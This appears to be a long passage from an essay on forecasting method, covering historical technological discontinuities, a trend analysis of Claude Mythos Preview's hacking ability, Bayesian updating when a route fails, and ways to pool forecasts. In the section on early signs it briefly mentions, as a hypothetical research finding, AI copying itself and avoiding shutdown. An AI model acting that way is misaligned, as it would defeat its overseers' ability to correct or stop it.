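size = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and now reaches 800. It has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counts anything above 10 years as a discontinuity and calls those above 100 years "large". It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend rather than from noisy or sparse data.

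AI Impacts (2015), on a page last updated in 2021, reports 88 discontinuities in 38 trends. It counts 39 as large, 20 as robust and 14 as both. Ten events caused those 14, because one event can affect several trends. The events include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor that worked at far higher temperatures than earlier ones. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculates that 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity, but that such discontinuities occurred at a rate of only about 0.1% per trend per year.

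Several of these jumps happened without any sudden change in the underlying technology. For decades, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes were getting faster every year, but they could not fly far enough to affect the speed record for the crossing. In 1919 one crossed nonstop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so years of gradual improvement appeared in the record all at once. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, which Grace thinks someone watching the speed and range of rockets could have predicted.

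These cases are a good reason to think about routes. Extrapolating the trend for ships would have missed the aeroplane, while someone who had named flight as a route and tracked its range could have seen the jump coming. It would have helped to extrapolate the trends for both the technology that held the record and the one that was catching up.

Fifteen of the 38 trends also had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace warns that this was a quick observation, but Epoch AI found a similar pattern when reasoning models appeared, with a single jump followed by a steeper trend.

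The study included two AI trends, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and neither had a sudden jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet, the network that began the rise of modern neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, though that comparison used just two years of earlier data. AlexNet mattered mainly because of what researchers built afterwards, so an important advance can produce only a small jump in accuracy.

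AI Impacts chose its cases partly because people had suggested that they contained jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a different sample of 50 technologies and finds big discontinuities in 12. It assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives about 4 in 50, or 8%, instead of 32%.

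A threshold of ten years is also very high for AI. When the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies it by about 145,000. A model would have to jump from three-hour tasks to tasks that take one person about 200 years of full-time work. The low base rate of such jumps is therefore almost no evidence of how likely jumps equal to six months or a year of progress are, and these smaller jumps could still leave governments and companies unprepared.

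### Claude Mythos Preview against the trend

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked this by combining about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one scale and drawing a line through the results since early 2025.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Some people had thought the two models equally good, partly because some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

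These tests mostly measure how well a model can exploit flaws. The evidence on finding new ones is less clear. At 21 major organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

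Mythos Preview was a capability jump in exploiting flaws, since even the low end of the range is above zero. It was nowhere near a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, because seven months is far short of ten years. But seven months is about half the length of the trend that Epoch AI had to work with. A model can easily depart from a trend line fitted to so little data, and people were studying Mythos Preview because it had looked exceptional.

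*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, adds that a straight line on a graph does not rule out a huge jump in practical effect, as happened with the aeroplane. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into full control over what a program does, which earlier models could rarely do. Passing that threshold matters more to an attacker than how many months early it happened.

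### Choosing the comparison group

How likely a jump in AI seems depends heavily on which past cases one compares it with:

| Comparison group | How often jumps occurred |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 38 trends, over their whole recorded history | 32% had a large, robust one |
| The other sample of 50 technologies | About 8% |
| The 38 trends, in any one decade | About 1% per trend |
| Chess programs and image recognition | None, even of ten years |
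| Hacking ability of leading AI models since early 2025 | One model was seven months ahead and another three |

The AI trends are the most similar to the case in question, but two trends are too few to give a reliable base rate. If a third of all AI trends had a large jump at some time, a sample of two would still contain none almost half the time. The wider groups have more examples, but they include less similar ones, such as pyramids and steamships. The chance of seeing a large jump also depends on how many abilities one is watching. If each trend has a 1% chance of a jump per decade, the chance of at least one jump among 20 unrelated trends is about 18% per decade.

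The choice of curve can matter just as much. If ship size grows exponentially, the steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s was about 400 years ahead of its time. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that reached infinite size in the late 1860s. By that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships can't be infinitely large, so a curve that fits the past well can still be a bad forecast.

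AI trends also rest on few independent measurements. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public records of 62 AI systems and found that 73% of the measurements came from METR's tests of task length. METR has revised those tests, and judging by the seven models with results on both versions, a doubling on the old version is about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on the old version would therefore be less than six on the new one, even though the models were the same. Costa's sample did not cover every system, but it shows why forecasts based on the same tests should not count as separate evidence.

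The right group of past pandemics to count depends mostly on the decision. A hospital needs the rate for all pandemics, while a company that makes influenza vaccine needs the rate for influenza pandemics. The danger is choosing the group after seeing the resulting rate. Kilbourne's eleven-year cycle came from only three dates, and a longer record did not support it.

For some routes, people disagree about which events to count. One example is human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. Good Judgment's forecasters gave a 25% chance that COVID-19 came from research. If COVID-19 is therefore counted as a quarter of an event, the rate over 109 years is 0.2% a year, close to the 0.3% that the biosecurity experts gave. With Pinker's 60%, the rate is 0.55%. If one counts only the last 50 years, because laboratory work on viruses was much rarer before then, the two rates become 0.5% and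 1.2%. The 1977 influenza would raise all four rates if it came from a laboratory and killed more than 100,000 people.

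## Revising a forecast when its route fails, and weighting the two kinds

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an influenza pandemic in the next ten years at 22%. This is the sum of 12% for a virus from birds (route A), 5% for a virus from pigs (route B) and 5% for anything else. The figures are invented, and each covers only the first pandemic of the period, so the three do not overlap. The other 78% is the chance of no influenza pandemic.

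Biologists then prove that no bird virus can start one. The forecaster should delete the 12% and rescale what is left so that it adds up to 100% again:

new total = (5% + 5%) ÷ (100% − 12%) = 10 ÷ 88 ≈ 11%

The forecast roughly halves, from 22% to about 11%, because bird flu is ruled out but the other routes are still possible. Simply subtracting bird flu's share gives 10%, which is close enough here, but subtraction gives far too low a figure when the failed route was a likely one. If route A had 60% and the other two had 10% each, the total would be 80%. Ruling out A would leave 20% for the other routes out of the remaining 40%, so the new forecast would be 50%, while subtraction would give 20%.

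### How much to leave for unlisted routes

After A is ruled out, the 5% for unlisted routes makes up half of the remaining forecast, and it is the figure with the least support. In the car experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues, mechanics gave missing causes about half the weight they should have. If the forecaster has made the same mistake and the right figure is 10%, the total after ruling out A is 15 ÷ 88, or 17%.

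Teams searching for lost people face this problem too. Hill (2012) explains in *Cognition in the woods* that planners divide the search area into segments, give each a probability and reserve a share for the "rest of the world", meaning anywhere outside the area. Each time searchers fail to find the person, some probability moves to the places they have not searched. Suppose one planner starts with 20% for the rest of the world and another with 5%, and a full search of the area would find a person there 70% of the time. After one failed search, the first planner's probability for the rest of the world rises to 45% and the second's to 15%. After two, the second planner's has reached only 37%, and that planner may still be sending teams to the same area.

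Hill reports that long delays in finding a missing person most often occur because the person has left the search area and planners are slow to extend it. The American coast guard calls a similar problem at sea "scenario lock". In Hill's experiment, 32 men with search experience considered the case of a missing deer hunter. Those who went through five ways he could have left the search area raised their average probability that he was outside it from 19% to 22%. Those who went through five parts of the search area lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. Only 11 of the 32 showed the effect, so listing neglected routes helps only modestly.

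The opposite mistake is to turn neutral evidence about many possibilities into strong support for the claim that one or another of them is true, which the philosopher John Norton warns against in *Cosmic Confusions* (2010). A forecaster who knows nothing about 30 imagined routes might give each a 1% chance "to be safe". If the routes are independent, that implies a 26% chance of at least one, which comes entirely from the length of the list. A better guide is how often outcomes of this kind have come about by routes that nobody had named.

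### When the route is merely silent

Usually the route hasn't appeared yet, but nobody has ruled it out. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) analyse this case in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, using the example of a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely. The chance that it is in the desk falls to 67% after four drawers turn out to be empty, and to 33% after seven.

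If p is the starting chance of a route and f is the share of its risk that should already have shown itself, then

remaining chance = p × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − p × f)

If bird flu has not caused a pandemic halfway through the ten years, and the risk was spread evenly, the 12% forecast falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.94, or about 6%. A technology that needs years of preparation may have only a fifth of its risk in the first half of the period, in which case a 12% forecast would fall only to about 10% if nothing had happened by the halfway point.

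A forecast can slide steadily downwards without being biased, even if the slide was likely from the start. This forecast began at 12%. There was a 6% chance that the route would appear in the first half of the period, which would have raised the forecast to 100%, and a 94% chance that it would not, which would have lowered the forecast to 6.4%. Weighted by their probabilities, those two outcomes average to 12%. The slide happens because the forecast has a fixed end date. Someone who asks every year about the *next* ten years should not lower the answer just because time has passed.

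As each drawer turns out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises, from 10% at the start to 17% after four drawers and 33% after seven. The second chance rises only because the desk has a last drawer. Influenza has no known last date, so the same reasoning does not support the feeling that a pandemic is overdue. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some biological barrier stops H5 viruses from ever causing a pandemic, and a 2% chance of an H5 pandemic each year if there is no barrier. After 20 years without one, the chance that there is no barrier has fallen from 50% to 40%, and the risk for the coming year has fallen from 1% to 0.8%.

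Falk and colleagues gave such problems to 61 students. Only 12 saw that after each failed step the overall chance falls while the chance for the next step rises, and none got the numbers right. Many did not change their estimate at all. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" When the researchers described a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of a new group got the right answers, because the locked drawers represented the chance that the letter was out of reach. None of them could then apply the method to waiting for a bus. A forecaster can use the same method by listing 100 equally likely futures, including those in which nothing happens, and crossing them off as they are ruled out.

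### Routes that share a cause

In the influenza example, ruling out A raised the chance of B from 5% to 5.7%. But when two routes depend on the same condition, the failure of one should lower the chance of the other.

Suppose two methods might each produce a certain AI capability by 2030. Each has a 30% chance if progress in the field is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow, and the odds of fast and slow are even. Each method therefore starts at 17.5%. If A fails, slow progress becomes more likely:

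P(fast, given that A failed) = (0.5 × 0.70) ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%

P(B, given that A failed) = 0.42 × 30% + 0.58 × 5% ≈ 15.6%

The fall is small because A would probably have failed even in a fast-moving field. A's success would have changed B's chance much more, raising it to 26%. A's failure also lowers B's chance more when the common cause matters more. If each method had a 60% chance of working with fast progress and 2% with slow, A's failure would lower B's chance from 31% to 19%.

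This calculation uses only the fact that A failed, but the reason it failed is often more informative. B's probability should fall a lot further if A failed because investors lost interest in the whole field, but it shouldn't fall at all if the cause was a flaw that only A has.

### When effort moves to another route

*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) describes a researcher looking for where a parasite lives. If it lives in only one environment and a good test finds none in soil, the researcher should think it more likely to be in water. That result changes only the researcher's beliefs. In technology, a failure can also change the actual chances of success, because the people and money behind the failed route go elsewhere.

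In the AI example, the chance that method B would work fell to 15.6% after A failed. If A's researchers then switch to B and double its odds of working, that chance rises to 27%. The chance that at least one method would work was 30% before A failed, so the switch restores most of the loss. Something like this happened in 2024, when AI companies turned to reasoning models as the gains from pretraining shrank.

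A forecaster who foresaw the switch should have included it in the original figure for B, and adding it again would count it twice. It therefore helps to state whether each route's probability assumes that effort won't shift to another route. This hardly matters for natural pandemics, because nobody is trying to cause them. It matters more for terrorism, where a group that cannot get nuclear material may try a pathogen instead. Closing one route may then reduce the total risk by less than that route's share.

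### The chance that the model is wrong

All of these revisions assume that the forecaster has set the problem up correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. The full probability of an event X is

P(X) = P(X if sound) × P(sound) + P(X if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

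A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They sort flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because a calculation mixed imperial and metric units. By this scheme, Kilbourne's eleven-year influenza cycle was a failure of theory, and Cotra's growth rate for algorithms was a failure of the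 model.

Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. One safety study of a particle collider took about 30 steps to show that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can generally lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Doubt lowers very high estimates. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes a hypothetical election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Nobody should be that sure, because the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than one in a billion.

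Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if their method has a 90% chance of being mistaken, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error makes no practical difference to a forecast between 5% and 50%, but route-specific forecasts about new technologies and diseases are wrong much more often than that. For example, the calculation with seven steps of 50% each gives a bioweapon project a 0.8% chance of success. If there is a 20% chance that this calculation is misleading, perhaps because people can retry failed steps, and the chance of success in that case is 10%, the estimate becomes 0.8 × 0.8% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.6%, about three times as high.

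The formula requires a figure for the case in which the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues call this the hardest part to estimate. A route-neutral forecast is often the best available estimate of the outcome in that case. If the story about how the pandemic will start turns out to be worthless, a forecaster can still use the rate at which pandemics start.

### Weighting the forecasts by what they predicted

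The weight on each kind of forecast should change as evidence comes in. The rule is to multiply each weight by the probability that the forecast gave to that evidence, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%.

Suppose one model predicts that a dangerous capability will come by a particular route, with a 70% chance of visible progress along it by now. None has appeared, which had a 30% chance under this model. It had an 80% chance under a route-neutral model, in which little was likely to happen so early.

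| | Route-specific model | Route-neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Chance it gave to the silence so far | 30% | 80% |
| Weight × chance | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| New weight | 27% | 73% |
| Its forecast for the years ahead | 20% | 5% |

The combined forecast is 0.27 × 20% + 0.73 × 5%, or 9.1%. Keeping the equal weights would give 12.5%. Each model's figure, 20% or 5%, must already account for the silence.

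The starting weights still matter. A forecaster who began with 80% on the route-specific model would now have 60% on it and a combined forecast of 14%. A second period of silence, equally unlikely under that model, would cut the first forecaster's weight on it from 27% to 12%.

Evidence can also favour the forecast that names a route. Suppose one forecaster, who expected AI to speed up AI research, had given a 40% chance to a doubling in the pace of progress at a leading company by late 2026, and another, who extended the old trend, had given it 10%. If the two forecasts started with equal weights, METR's finding at Anthropic would raise the first to 80% and lower the second to 20%. Events that both forecasters expected hardly change the weights, which is why the first year and a half of AI 2027 was a weak test of its predicted takeoff.

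The method is unreliable if people choose the probabilities after they know what happened. A supporter of the route is likely to remember having expected a slow start, so someone has to record the 30% beforehand. The rule also compares only the models on the list. If two models start with equal weight, and the evidence had a 1% chance under one and a 4% chance under the other, the second ends up with 80% of the weight even though both are probably wrong.

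### When each kind deserves more weight

Before there is evidence of this sort, the starting weights have to come from the nature of the problem.

Small errors in the probability of each step compound as a route gets longer, if they all point the same way. If a forecaster gives each step 80% and the truth is 90%, a two-step route comes out at 64% instead of 81%, which is tolerable, but an eight-step route comes out at 17% instead of 43%. People also disagree about how much to rely on long chains. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and found the worried group more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. They do not know whether that willingness goes with better or worse forecasting.

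Five pandemics since 1918 give a rough base rate. With no past cases, the estimate depends on the statistician's starting assumption. If something has not happened in 50 years, two standard rules put its chance in the next ten at about 16% and about 9%, and the record gives no reason to prefer either. Forecasters should then give more weight to what they know about particular routes, even if that knowledge is shaky.

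A base rate is less useful when its causes are known to have changed. If the port in the opening example replaced its dockers with automatic cranes, the mayor could learn little about next year from fifty years of strikes. The historical rate of laboratory escapes has the same weakness. A forecaster who can measure such a change can adjust the base rate for it. If the change is large and hard to measure, the forecaster has to rely more on reasoning about the route.

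The weighting depends on how far ahead the forecast is for. When a storm is already on the radar, tomorrow's forecast should rest on the storm and hardly at all on the yearly rate of closures. Over twenty years, something unlisted has far more time to happen. If new routes have a 2% chance of producing the outcome each year, the chance that they produce it within twenty years is 33%. This favours the route-neutral forecast at long range, unless the causes are also changing quickly. In AI they are, so neither kind of forecast deserves much confidence about 2045.

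### Two ways to average

Forecasters also have to choose how to average estimates. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%. The alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which is found by multiplying the odds (1 to 99 and 1 to 9) and taking the square root. This gives about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. It gives extreme estimates more influence than the ordinary average does. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average.

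Which average to use depends on why there are two numbers. In the weighting example, the forecaster thinks that one of two incompatible models is right but doesn't know which. The rules of probability then require the ordinary weighted average, which is 9.1%. The geometric version would give 7.5%.

When two experts each know something different, the geometric mean of their odds has tended to do better than the ordinary average on large collections of scored forecasts. It also gives the same result whether the experts update on news before or after their forecasts are combined. Suppose one expert says 1%, the other says 10%, and both learn something that multiplies the odds by five. The geometric mean gives 14% in either order. The ordinary average with fixed equal weights gives 20% if the experts update first and 23% if their forecasts are averaged first. This gap disappears if the weights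 also change according to how well each expert predicted the news.

*Support for Geometric Pooling* reports that when people share starting beliefs but have seen different evidence, ordinary averaging with fixed positive weights cannot in general reach the conclusion that one person with all the evidence would reach.

The choice of average matters most for small risks of very large losses. If two estimates of the probability of a catastrophe are 10% and 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric average about 1%, so the expected loss is about five times as large with the ordinary average. That difference is a reason for a government deciding how much to spend on precautions to use the ordinary average whenever the estimates come from rival models.

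### Choosing signs and review dates

A sign is useful if it is much more likely when the route is opening than when it isn't. For example, officials in March 1976 could have put the chance of a swine flu pandemic at 10%, and judged a second outbreak by August to be 60% likely if a pandemic was coming and 5% likely if not.

| By August | New chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|
| A second outbreak | 57% |
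| No second outbreak | 4.5% |

Sencer and Millar later argued that a quiet spring proved little. If so, a second outbreak by August might have been only 20% likely even with a pandemic coming, and its absence would lower the 10% forecast to 8.6%. Sencer and Sabin would then have disagreed about whether a coming pandemic made a second outbreak 60% or 20% likely, which specialists could at least have discussed.

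The possible new forecasts, weighted by the chance of each result, must average to the old one, so someone whose forecast would rise whatever happened has made a mistake. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the chance of seeing a particular sign at 20%. If the sign appears, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. These forecasts are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%.

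Karger and colleagues advise against using signs that closely track one another. Counting such signs separately overstates the evidence. In the example above, a second outbreak multiplies the odds of a pandemic by 12. If two laboratories report the same outbreak, treating the reports as separate signs would multiply the odds by 144 and give a probability of 94% instead of 57%. The three indicators behind the later AI 2027 dates also overlap, though less completely.

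Even good early signs may do little to resolve disagreements between forecasters. The groups that Rosenberg and colleagues studied spent eight weeks looking for events before 2030 that would bring their views on AI catastrophe closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would make the worried group less so. On average, the researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Much of the disagreement was about what would happen decades later, and early signs provide little evidence about that.

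Far-off outcomes also leave forecasters without feedback on whether they chose good signs. As a partial substitute, Karger and colleagues propose having separate teams of proven forecasters predict each other's judgments, including which questions are most informative. The teams get a score within days, but it measures agreement with other good forecasters, who can all share a blind spot.

A review date lets forecasters treat the absence of an expected event as evidence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments decide in advance which events would force them to reconsider their plans. For example, AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or automating more than half of AI research, would undermine plans that assume powerful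 AI is far away. Sarma and colleagues would use different evidence for different decisions. Programmes for displaced workers can respond to changes in employment, while safety rules should respond to what the models can do.

Their triggers cover only fast progress. A complete plan would also set a date after which forecasters shift towards slower forecasts if these events haven't happened, and state how large that shift should be.

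### How often to revise, and by how much

The best evidence on revising forecasts comes from a four-year tournament on world politics. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who forecast on 481 questions and could change their answers at any time. Those who made frequent, small changes were about half a standard deviation more accurate than average, and those who made large, infrequent changes were less accurate than average by about the same amount. The typical forecaster made two forecasts per question, with updates of 20 percentage points, while superforecasters made about five, with updates of 11 points.

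Forecasters who made small changes were more accurate mostly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so their results don't show that everyone should make small changes. Those who revised often started no better than others but improved as the question went on. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores with each change made 20% to 30% larger, the final forecasts became 0.3% more accurate. If anything, people had been a little too cautious. The evidence for revising often is stronger than the evidence for making small changes, although frequency did not clearly predict accuracy among the superforecasters.

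These questions were also open for a median of only 81 days, and news about them arrived constantly. A forecast about a pandemic in the next ten years may get no useful news for two years and then a great deal in a week. When biologists rule out a route that made up more than half of the forecast, the forecast should drop from 22% to 11%. Lowering it only to 20% because good forecasters make small updates would be a mistake.

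AI forecasters show some of the same patterns. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked two AI systems as they researched questions and revised their probabilities. On 229 questions, one system's average error score fell from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last forecasts, with little improvement in the final quarter of the research. Both systems also became more confident as they researched, but their forecasts did not always improve.

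### What a route-neutral forecast leaves out

Critics of the route-neutral forecast think it is a less safe fallback than it has seemed so far, because the assumptions behind a base rate are easier to miss when nobody has to write them down as steps. Someone who says "37% per decade" has assumed that the next ten years will resemble the last hundred. A route-specific forecast at least lets critics see which assumptions to challenge, as Cotra's did.

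Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) make this point about AI in *Dark Speculation*. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has thought of. An estimate based only on the first group leaves out the other two. They borrow the name "Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

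Their remedy is to produce detailed scenarios on purpose. The American government already does this for terrorism insurance. In one exercise it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb on a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday, with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest. Nobody thinks that exact event is likely, but insurers need the detail because they cannot estimate the damage from an unspecified "terrorist attack".

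Vivid stories can inflate probabilities, as they did when Tetlock's experts imagined the break-up of Canada. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write the scenarios and an independent group of insurance specialists estimate how likely and how costly they are. This should keep the writers from overrating their own stories, but readers may still be impressed by them. Forecasters still need to check the sum of the probabilities against a base rate where one exists.

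Critics also complain that a route-neutral forecast doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues write that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change it, and they would rather ask how the forecast changes under different policies. This is a fair complaint about prevention. A government can't decide whether to vaccinate poultry or inspect laboratories from a 22% chance of a pandemic, and needs the route-specific forecasts of 12% and 5% for that.

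A forecast that names the route is a poorer guide to spending on hospital beds and other preparations that help in most pandemics. If that spending were based only on bird flu, it would fall to zero once bird flu was ruled out, even though an 11% chance of a pandemic remained. The two forecasts can therefore guide different parts of the same budget, provided that the probabilities for the listed routes and for all unlisted routes add up to the total. If they don't, at least one of the figures is wrong, and it is better to find that out before spending the money.
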